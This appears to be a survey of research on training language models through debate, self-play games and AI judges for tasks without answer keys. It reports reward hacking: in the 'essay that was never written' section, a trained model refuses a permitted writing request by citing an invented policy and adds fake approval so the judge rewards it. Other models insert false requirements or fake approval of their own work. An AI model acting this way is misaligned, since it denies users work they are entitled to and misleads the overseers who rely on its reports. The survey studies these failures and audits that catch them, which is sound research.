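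Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, also rewards agreement. It trains a model to prefer the reasoning of debaters who ended up in the majority over that of debaters in the minority. Its reported gains on tests outside its training are larger, at 16.3% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 11.6% on CommonsenseQA.

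Agreement can substitute for correctness as a reward when models are right more often than they agree on the same mistake, which is plausible for arithmetic. On a contested philosophical question, rewarding agreement would favor whichever opinion was most common among copies of the model.

### Games with rules in place of a judge

Another line of work also trains models against an opponent, but the rules of a game such as noughts and crosses determine the winner. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with their own training, where a weak model sets the reward. A player in such a game cannot win by exploiting a judge, as a debater can.

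This work began with *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it without realising. The defender wins by guessing the word first. A program can do most of the judging by searching the conversation for the word. Two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, first imitated games played by GPT-4 and then trained on games they had won against themselves. LLaMA's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 52.6.

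After self-play on two cooperative guessing games, the same model scored lower than when it started. This might show that having an opponent helps, although one of the games, which involved guessing cities, also covered far fewer topics. Cheng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three games: noughts and crosses, simplified poker, and a negotiation over resources. After 400 training steps, the average score on eight tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 39.5% to 49.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The training included no problems like those in the tests.

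The gains were much smaller for models already trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and a DeepSeek reasoning model gained 1.4. Some of the improvement in the base models may come from habits that ordinary training also teaches, such as working step by step and putting the final answer in the place the grading program checks.

The reasoning gains also depended on whether the opponent improved during training. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests than a model trained through self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model had learned to exploit that opponent.

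To see what had carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

These labels record the kind of reasoning a model used, not whether it was correct. One published example of expected-value reasoning contains a serious mistake. The problem is to find the average of *A* + *BC* + *DEF* over every ordering of six numbers. The model calculates the average of *BC* by multiplying the average of *B* by the average of *C*, which assumes the two are independent. They are not, because *B* and *C* are always different entries from the same list. If the list were 1 and −1, each would average 0, but their product would always be −1. The model carried a method over from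 poker without learning when it applies.

### Habits that win games

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward for winning cannot distinguish general reasoning from habits that are useful only in the game. A poker player might win a hand by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and comparing their expected values. Training reinforces both equally, but only the second helps with mathematics.

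A replication of the SPIRAL training using its official code got weaker results. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, less than half the gain SPIRAL reported. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of only two problems. The starting model's scores also differ between the two papers, so the tests were probably not run in the same way. Still, the size of the original gain seems to depend on details of the set-up.

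STRATAGEM changes the reward by having GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game. If *A* is how much better the result was than the model's average in that role, the adjusted value is

*A*′ = *Aφ* + 0.2*ψ*,

where *φ*, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and *ψ*, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. Suppose a win gives *A* = 0.5. If the reasoning is abstract and develops well (*φ* = 1, *ψ* = 1), the win counts for 0.7. If it relies on game-specific rules and gets worse (*φ* = 0, *ψ* = −1), the value is −0.2, and training discourages the winning play.

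The eight-test average rose to 43.3% with this reward. But the method gives up the main advantage of games, because a model's judgment now sets part of the reward. The ratings for abstraction rose steadily during training, which could reflect better reasoning or just more phrases like "expected value". The improvement on tests with answer keys suggests that more than the wording changed. A developer couldn't make that check on a task without an answer key.

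### Reasoning, criticism or persuasion

A debate-trained model might do better on a new task because it reasons better, criticises answers better or argues more persuasively. Comparing it with the same model before training cannot distinguish these explanations, and any extra training might have helped. Some of the studies included a closer comparison:

| Study | What set the reward | Closest comparison | Advantage on other tasks |
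|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, self-debate | Answer key | The same kind of training without debates | 1.7 points |
| Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | Rules of the game | Imitating GPT-4's games, then ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Rules of the game | Imitating a stronger model's games | 4.8 points |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Rules of the game and GPT-4's ratings | SPIRAL's reward for winning alone | 5.8 points |

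Researchers can test whether debate training improves reasoning by having the trained model answer alone and comparing it with a model that had the same amount of training on the same questions but no opponent. The self-debate study came close to this. Because debates add to the computation used in training, the researchers also stopped one SDRL run after 125 steps and compared it with 200 steps of ordinary training. The SDRL model was still ahead after a debate, by 55.8% to 52.9%, but slightly behind before it, by 51.8% to 52.8%. This suggests that the model had become better at revising its answers after reading others, but some of its gain in unaided accuracy may have come from the extra training. The comparison covered only mathematics.

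Testing whether a critic has improved requires right and wrong solutions to new kinds of problems. The critic should find more of the real errors without reporting more false ones. The self-debate researchers had a model grade critiques of mathematics solutions, and the average total rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9. Specificity rose from 0.69 to 0.91 out of 2, while correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. A critic that becomes specific faster than it becomes correct could mislead a judge that trusts detail. None of these studies graded critiques on a subject outside the training.

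One way to test for persuasion is to assign the trained debater right and wrong answers at random, on a new subject and before a new judge. If its win rate rises about equally for right and wrong answers, it has learned to persuade. If its win rate rises mainly when it is right, its arguments are helping the judge. DebateQD assigned sides in this way, but only on questions about stories. The studies that tested debaters on a new subject did not use a judge.

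### Ethics without an opponent

No published experiment appears to have trained models to debate before a judge and then tested them on philosophy, ethics or essay writing. The closest is a Google DeepMind experiment that rewarded models for moral arguments, but no opponent replied to those arguments.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program confirmed that each one contained two duties a person could fulfil separately but not together. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and those it preferred earned more reward.

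Some of what the model learned carried over to other moral questions. On ambiguous choices, swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the reversals to 2.1% without any training.

The model's judgments did not improve in other ways. When given each side's account of an everyday conflict in turn, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often. On a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables, which does have an answer key, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

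The model's style changed more clearly. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less. Of the style features De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured, words of obligation were most strongly linked to the reward. The model had apparently learned to sound decisive, and this carried over to new questions more readily than any improvement in moral judgment. An opponent might have objected to a verdict given without reasons, but nobody has tested whether that would have changed what the model learned.

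## What happens when models are trained or judged on tasks with no answer key?

Without an answer key, researchers have to measure something other than accuracy. Some use a stronger model's scores, while others count debate wins or have a model rate the arguments. All of these measures can go up while the answers get worse.

### A stronger model in place of the key

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used plain RLAIF to train chat models on general requests, such as essays and advice. The models had no opponent, so the experiment shows the problem that a critic would have to solve. In place of an answer key, a reference judge scored each response from 0 to 9. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI.

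The researchers used the reference judge's scores for about 164,000 responses to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through rewards for matching its scores. The researchers then trained three chat models against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference judge to score the models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

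The chat models' rewards from the small judges rose almost to the maximum in nearly every run. When the small judge did not reason, scores from the reference judge peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

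A small judge's agreement with the reference judge before this training poorly predicted the outcome. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with scoring rubrics | 0.90 | Fell |
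| 4 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High |
| 4 billion, reasoned but learned only from scores | 0.85 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoned but learned only from scores | 0.86 | Fell |

The judge that agreed most often with the reference judge still led to reward hacking, even though the reference judge had written a separate rubric for each request. The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often but had opposite effects.

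### An essay that was never written

Liu and colleagues read the responses of a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had stopped doing what users asked, although the scores alone suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about habits. The reference judge treated the policy as real and approved the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and the model used the same strategy in all of them. The judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, and adding rules aimed at this one did not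 help.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8%. This second model added false requirements that its own response met to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. The chat models that started from Qwen scored lower.

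Kenton and colleagues suggested using a more powerful judge that had no part in training to score small-scale training runs on tasks without an answer key. That check would have failed here, because both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 preferred the deceptive responses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the small judges needed to learn from the reference judge's reasoning, not just its scores. The table fits that conclusion, but the small judges may also have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating it, so that whatever fooled them also fooled the reference judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

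A critic could have pointed out that the policy did not exist. In the mathematics runs, the proposer stopped inventing approval for its own work once it trained with a critic, but nobody has repeated the chat experiment with a critic. People could also easily spot this failure because the essay was missing, whereas a fluent essay with a weak argument would be much harder to catch.

### Debates on matters of opinion

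*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The same group later tested human judges on science questions. In this earlier experiment, they did not train the models. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief, dropping questions on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

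All four models won more often when they defended a position they already held. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because they consider arguing against one's own belief a kind of lying, even when no answer is correct.

A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. The sides they believed in would then win more often, even if the debaters argued for them no better than for the opposing sides. Whichever models were debating, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time. The judge probably had opinions of its own, and some of the dilemmas had one side that was easier to defend. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's opinions, so they can't rule out this explanation.

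A second measure gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It generally rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not check whether winning or argument quality was the better guide to the truth.

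The experiment also shows a risk of letting debaters choose their own positions. Before some debates, the researchers told the models that the judge would disagree with their belief, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. A proposer that picks its own answer, as in the mathematics runs, could earn more reward on a question of opinion by learning what the judge already thinks.

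### The winner changed with the judge's values

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue that debate is most valuable on "defeasible" questions, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Their system, CHAL, gives each debater a philosophical outlook and a structured record of its position. The record contains a thesis, the claims that support it, and the definitions, assumptions and evidence behind those claims, with strengths between 0 and 1. Debaters challenge one another's records and reply to the challenges. A judge scores both sides of each exchange for logic and for ethics, and rules for whichever side leads by a set margin. The debaters then revise their records, but their model weights do not change.

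Giovannelli and Kent evaluate CHAL by ablation, changing one part of the system and observing the effect. In their main experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", both played by OpenAI's o4-mini, debated whether free will exists. They held ten debates with each of three judges, always from the same opening positions. One judge scored only logic, one scored only ethics by duty-based standards, and one gave the two equal weight.

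| What the judge scored | Debates won by the Empiricist | Debates won by the Supernaturalist | Exchanges left unresolved | Final thesis strength (Empiricist / Supernaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 8% | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Logic and ethics | 10 | 0 | 12% | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73% | 0.52 / 0.52 |

(The ethics-only wins add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

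The reversal is real but smaller than the wins suggest. The debaters argued mostly about logic, so the ethics-only judge had nothing to decide in most exchanges, and the two theses finished equally strong. Giovannelli and Kent say the judge determines which position is most defensible by a given standard, and they do not claim that any of the judges found the truth about free will. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, the choice of standard would largely determine which view of free will the model learned to defend.

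Thesis strength isn't a measure of truth either. CHAL calculates it as

(average strength of the claims) × *n*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims. The Empiricist began with three claims and a thesis strength of 0.50, so its claims had an average strength of about 0.67. Adding a fourth claim of the same strength would raise the thesis to 0.67 × 4/5 ≈ 0.53. Spreading a case over more claims therefore makes the thesis look stronger, whether or not the new claim adds an independent reason to believe it.

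One exchange shows how hard it is to score a philosophical argument. The Supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. The Empiricist replied that people hold deterministic systems, such as AI and corporations, responsible all the time. The Supernaturalist answered that by responsibility it meant truly deserving blame, not being sanctioned because sanctions are useful. The judge called this shifting the goalposts and scored the exchange 0.9 to 0.4 for the Empiricist.

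Giovannelli and Kent agree that narrowing the claim was correct, but they defend the ruling because the original claim didn't mention the distinction and the debater could add it later. Their defense is reasonable, and making a debater say which kind of responsibility it means is useful philosophy, but the clarification is still scored as a defeat. A model trained on such scores might learn to state its claims precisely from the start, or to avoid claims that need fine distinctions.

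The Supernaturalist also adapted to the logic-only judge. After losing its arguments about souls, it turned to neuroscience, and the average number of pieces of evidence in its record rose from 2 to 8.7. Giovannelli and Kent say its philosophy was unrecognizable by the last round. The same changes could come from learning from good objections or from learning only which arguments the judge favors.

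### Discussion with no winner

Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, avoided rewarding persuasion by giving the models no goal except staying true to their worldview. Seven agents, including an environmental scientist, an economist and an advocate for Indigenous rights, discussed nine questions about carbon markets for five rounds each. Some could store notes, and some could also use their private reflections to rewrite parts of their own instructions. Bailey describes this as an implicit form of meta-learning, in which an agent picks up habits that improve its later answers, though again the models' weights did not change.

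After the discussions, the agents answered new questions, and GPT-4.1 compared answers from different versions of the same character. The judging instructions gave the most weight to depth of knowledge, followed by evidence and strategic thinking. With Qwen3-30B as the underlying model, agents that could rewrite their own instructions had an Elo rating of 1294, compared with 1143 for the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. Agents that could only store notes did no better than the baseline, at 1136. The gain from rewriting instructions was similar with o4-mini. People who judged a random fifth of the comparisons agreed with GPT-4.1 on 80% of them.

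This is evidence that the rewritten instructions produced answers that both GPT-4.1 and people preferred. It is unclear whether the discussion was responsible, because no agent had the chance to reflect and rewrite its instructions without hearing from the others. These preferences also don't show that the advice about carbon markets was any better.

Bailey also looked for improvement in the transcripts, but one example is less convincing than it first appears. After the first round on how to measure social equity, the environmental scientist resolved to use less academic jargon and to prepare case studies. Its next statement had as much jargon as the first and recommended "case study-validated mechanisms" without naming a case.

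By the ninth discussion, two agents with opposing views both recommended feedback loops, flexible metrics and repeated validation. The advocate for Indigenous rights had first warned that large projects could dispossess communities, but now said that rapid deployment was a product of Indigenous sovereignty. Bailey considers this position more sophisticated. It may be, but the agent didn't show how the conflict between speed and consent could be resolved, and only asserted that it could. An opponent with a reason to find weaknesses might have asked for an example.

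### Does debate help only when the critic can check?

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule for when debate is useful, based on experiments in cleaning errors out of data tables. In these experiments, a critic comments on a proposer's work and the proposer revises it, but no judge picks a winner.

Let *g* be the share of items the proposer already has right, *c* the share the critic assesses correctly, and *r* the chance that the proposer fixes an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps if it repairs more wrong items than it spoils right ones:

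(1 − *g*)*cr* > *g*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the proposer answers 60% of items correctly and fixes half of the errors the critic finds. If the critic is right 80% of the time, debate corrects 16% of the items (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5) and spoils 12% (0.6 × 0.2), so it helps. If the critic is right only 70% of the time, debate corrects 14% and spoils 18%, so it hurts. This calculation assumes that the proposer accepts mistaken objections as readily as sound ones.

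Under this rule, the critic must be very accurate when errors are hard to fix. For writing a whole data-cleaning procedure, Parmar and colleagues put *g* at 0.87 and *r* at about 0.2. At those values, the critic would have to be correct about 97% of the time just to avoid doing harm.

They tested the rule against 19 comparisons from eight earlier papers and report that it produced no false positives. Debate did well where a critic could check an answer against firm evidence, as in arithmetic or code with tests. Results were mixed on medical questions and several general question-answering benchmarks, which they rated as hard to check.

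The survey supports the generalisation only weakly. The rule needs three numbers, but the paper rates the critic's ability to check only as "high" or "low", and it does not report that the raters were blind to the results. Of the ten comparisons it sets out, it rates two low and eight high, including translation, where a critic often has to rely on judgment. Parmar and colleagues also say that debate made no difference in some cases where the rule predicted a benefit, which would normally count as false positives.

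The comparisons also cover different methods. Some come from cooperative debate, where much of the improvement may be due to voting. Another comes from Reflexion, in which a model revises its own code after seeing test results. The one clear case of debate before a judge is the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which the judge could not read the story. All ten comparisons, including the two rated low, have some automatic way to score the result. The survey therefore compares easy-to-check tasks with hard-to-check ones, and leaves out tasks with no answer key.

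Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same paper that kept the task the same but varied the critic's ability to check. The score was the share of cleaning steps that referred to columns the table contained. A critic that could only write comments lowered Claude's score by 7.0 points compared with working alone. When the critic could run code on the table, the score returned to the level Claude reached alone. It rose 5.3 points above that level when the proposer was also told to accept only objections that cited specific data. Giving the proposer the same tool but no critic did not help.

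In an analysis of the comment-only debates, the proposer agreed with 95% of the critic's points, and about half of the steps it added in response addressed nonexistent problems. This is a danger for debates on open-ended questions, where a critic can always find something to object to. Such debates won't necessarily fail, though, because the critic can sometimes check something definite even without an answer key, such as whether an essay contradicts itself.

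## What does an answer key do when it is kept out of the reward, and what could replace it?

The main debate-training experiments kept the answer key out of the reward. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters with the judge's confidence, and Kenton and colleagues used their key only for measurement, except in the RLVR run. But both groups relied on a key to set up their experiments and to check whether training had worked. A developer who trains a model on philosophical questions has to do both without one.

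### Before training

A model learns little from questions it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so researchers use the key to choose questions between those extremes. Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that its main debater solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. Kenton and colleagues also needed the key to confirm that their judge was weaker than the model it supervised, by having the judge solve the problems itself. Researchers can't run that test on questions without an answer key, such as the problem of free will.

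In debates with assigned positions, the answer key ensures that one side is right. Arnesen and colleagues paired the correct answer to each reading question with the most tempting wrong one. Each question had four options, which make six possible pairs, and three of those leave out the correct answer. If they had drawn pairs at random, half of the debates would have had no correct side, and the judge would have rewarded whichever wrong answer sounded better.

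The key can also influence the reward without appearing in it. In the Qwen experiment on MATH problems, the researchers first ran debates without training. They revised the instructions for the debaters and the judge, partly to make the proposer's reward correlate closely with its accuracy, which they measured against the key. Training then used only the judge's verdicts.

Developers can make some training choices without an answer key. Arnesen and colleagues chose the form of the reward, and a lower learning rate for the second round of debate training, by checking which debaters won more often. A developer could do the same on philosophical questions, but a setting that produces better tricks would do just as well on this test as one that produces better arguments.

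### During and after training

During training, Kenton and colleagues could tell from the answer key that a critic with no word limit shouldn't have won nearly every debate, because many of the solutions it defeated were correct. On a hard philosophical question, a critic that wins 95% of its debates might be right, since most answers to such questions may have serious flaws. Without a key, the developer would not know whether to restrain the critic.

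The researchers also used accuracy to decide which rule changes to keep. They then used the answer key to choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. For each run, they found the step where they could be most confident that accuracy was high and reported the accuracy around that step. Picking the best point on a noisy curve makes every method look slightly better than it is.

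Finally, researchers need the key to measure the judge's accuracy. Without it, Arnesen and colleagues could have reported that their debaters won more often and quoted more, but not that the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate.

### Two runs with the same reward

Suppose a developer trains a proposer on questions without an answer key and can see only the proposer's average reward. The two invented runs below produce the same reward curve. In both, the judge accepts 90% of right answers throughout.

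| Point in training | Average reward in both runs | Healthy run: accuracy | Healthy run: wrong answers accepted | Hacked run: accuracy | Hacked run: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.66 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Middle | 0.72 | 70% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| End | 0.78 | 80% | 30% | 50% | 66% |

The reward is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, so it rises when the model becomes more accurate or better at convincing the judge of wrong answers. By the end of training, one model is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, but the developer sees a reward of 0.78 for both.

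Reading the answers may not reveal the problem either. Zhou examined wrong answers that had fooled the judge and found that those written after training were shorter on average than those written before it. The later answers were also neatly laid out, and their only fault was bad arithmetic.

In debate, a flat reward curve is just as ambiguous, because the proposer and critic could both be improving or both be learning tricks. Matching debaters from different points in the run, as Kenton and colleagues did, requires no key. If a proposer wins half its debates against its current critic and 60% against an earlier one, the critic has become harder to beat, but the developer still can't tell whether the critic finds more real errors or bluffs more convincingly.

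Because of this uncertainty, Kenton and colleagues valued debate's stable accuracy more than its higher peak. Suppose method X reaches 76% accuracy after 100 steps and then loses one point every ten steps, while method Y reaches 73% after 100 steps and stays there. An answer key would let a developer choose the checkpoint at step 100, where X is three points better. Without one, the developer might stop anywhere between steps 100 and 300, and over that range X averages 66%, seven points below Y.

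But a developer has to know in advance that accuracy won't fall after it peaks. The evidence that it doesn't fall under debate training comes from mathematics problems, where the researchers could track accuracy. Relying on that evidence for philosophy means assuming that the judge is no easier for the model to exploit there.

### Hidden audits

One remedy is to test the model regularly on similar questions that do have a key, which is hidden from the judge and not used in training. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit. If the judge accepts more and more answers while accuracy stays the same, the model is learning to fool the judge.

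An audit before training can also reveal the risk of judge hacking. Zhou multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. In the main mathematics experiment, the product was 0.51, so about half of the model's answers were mistakes that would earn a reward. A programming set-up scored about 0.31. Zhou uses the figure to rank set-ups by risk, not to predict how much judge hacking will occur.

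Some questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, could serve as an audit for philosophy. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe DTBench, a benchmark of 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The questions cover situations such as when an agent's choice is evidence about what a copy of it will do. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that another 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, for example on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has long divided philosophers. A developer could train a model on questions like these 130 and use the 407 with correct answers to audit it.

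But by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, which leaves few wrong answers for testing whether the judge accepts them. Zhou's results show how an audit on easy questions can mislead. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89% of the time, the same kind of training produced no judge hacking. A developer who had checked only those questions would have thought the method was safe for mathematics, where it failed badly.

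Audits are best at catching tricks that work on any subject, such as writing fake approval into a solution. They will miss tricks that work only on questions without a key. If a judge is sympathetic to one view of free will, a model can learn to defend that view, and no decision-theory question will reveal it. Audits also weaken with repeated use, because a developer who keeps whichever run scores best is selecting for high scores on those particular questions. Some audit questions should therefore stay unused until the end.

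### Experts who grade arguments

Experts may still be able to grade the arguments about a question when nobody can grade the answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of them, on topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and its overall quality.

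One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry her.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, is making a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on these scores without settling whether facts alone can ever imply a moral conclusion.

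Claude Opus 4 scored the first critique 0.9. If it had been the judge in a debate, it would have rewarded the critic for a bad objection, and the expert grades would have exposed the mistake.

The 2025 version of the dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, under the name LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Some other collections of graded arguments are larger but cover different material. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of such collections, describes one with 5,285 arguments from debate, question-answering and review forums. In another, seven experts graded 110 arguments, but their expertise was in computational linguistics and information retrieval.

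Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques in LMCA, so the best measure of agreement is how far other experts' ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings. In the 2025 results below, 0 means identical ratings, and the overall score usually counts for half of the difference.

| Second expert | Critiques rated by both | Expert's average difference from Cooper | GPT-5's average difference from Cooper |
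|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but not by much. In a more careful test, these four experts all rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. Their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.17. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because each expert's ratings were part of the average.

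Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In the first, the experts read a text differently and found each other's readings implausible. In the second, they disagreed about how convincing an imagined example was, and in the third, about whether the position had already allowed for the objection. These problems are common in philosophy, and more graders won't necessarily remove them. More encouragingly, the experts came to agree closely on how strong one critique was, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

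In the 2026 version, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. A developer could not use the dataset to detect improvements beyond that level.

Experts could test debate training by grading arguments from before and after it without knowing which were which, but this kind of blinding is hard to achieve. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, who could often tell anyway when a language model had written it. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could score well on the dataset partly by recognising their style. The graders also came from a small group, and any assumption they share will affect the grades. If debate training teaches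 a model to argue in a way that appeals to such people, the grades they give will rise too.

Experts can't supply the reward for a whole training run either. Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. The Qwen experiment ran 512 debates at every training step, so at ten minutes each, one step would take an expert about 85 hours.

A developer can instead use expert grades to train a model to judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the expert ratings. On critiques it had not seen, the trained judge closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers have not yet trained a model against this judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when they do. The natural way to detect it would be to have experts grade that model's arguments. The existing grades would not be enough, because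 the new arguments may contain tricks that never appeared in the original critiques.

### Planted errors and later concessions

A developer can also create a small answer key by planting an error in a good argument. For example, one argument is that if determinism is true, nobody could have acted otherwise, and if nobody could have acted otherwise, nobody deserves blame. The developer could rewrite it so that "could have acted otherwise" refers in the first premise to what is possible given the exact past, and in the second to what people could have done if they had wanted to. The conclusion would no longer follow, and the developer would know why, even though nobody has an answer key for whether people deserve blame.

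The test must also include the original argument, because a critic that objects to everything will find every planted error. Suppose a critic points out the change of meaning in 80 of 100 altered arguments but also claims to find one in 60 of the 100 originals. This critic has learned to raise a popular objection but has learned only a little about when it applies. The same pairs can test a judge, which should accept the altered argument less often than the original.

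Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that experimenters already know how to make. Many philosophical arguments fail because a premise that seemed obvious is false, or because nobody thought of an important case. The original arguments may also contain flaws, so an apparent false alarm might be correct. If the editing is clumsy, a critic could find the altered sentence by its style. The annotated error collections that Cooper and colleagues cite cover subjects such as computer programming, where people agree on what counts as a mistake, so a philosophical version would take more work to build.

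Another approach is to use flaws that authors later concede. The experimenter gives a critic the original text and checks whether its objections include the one that changed the author's mind. This tests critics on real mistakes, and because authors are usually reluctant to admit mistakes, a concession is evidence that the flaw exists. If the work was published, though, the model may have read the concession during training. Unpublished work avoids this problem. For example, the LMCA dataset includes 41 positions drawn from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and a developer could ask students who wrote similar essays which critiques they accept.

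Some authors will reject a sound objection to their work out of pride, and others will give in to a bad one because it sounds clever. When Cooper's group discussed their ratings, they had instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed, and authors could follow a similar rule. But a critic trained to win concessions would still have an incentive to exploit authors' weaknesses, just as critics now exploit the judge's, so the test is safer as an occasional check than as a reward.

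### Agreement between judges

A developer can also have models from different companies judge the same work. If only the judge used in training rates it highly, the trained model has probably learned that judge's quirks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured how much such judges disagree on open-ended work by asking Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether research plans met the items on a rubric. Their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.42 depending on the field, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was below 0.35 on whether a plan had overlooked any flaws, which is what a critic in a debate is supposed to find out.

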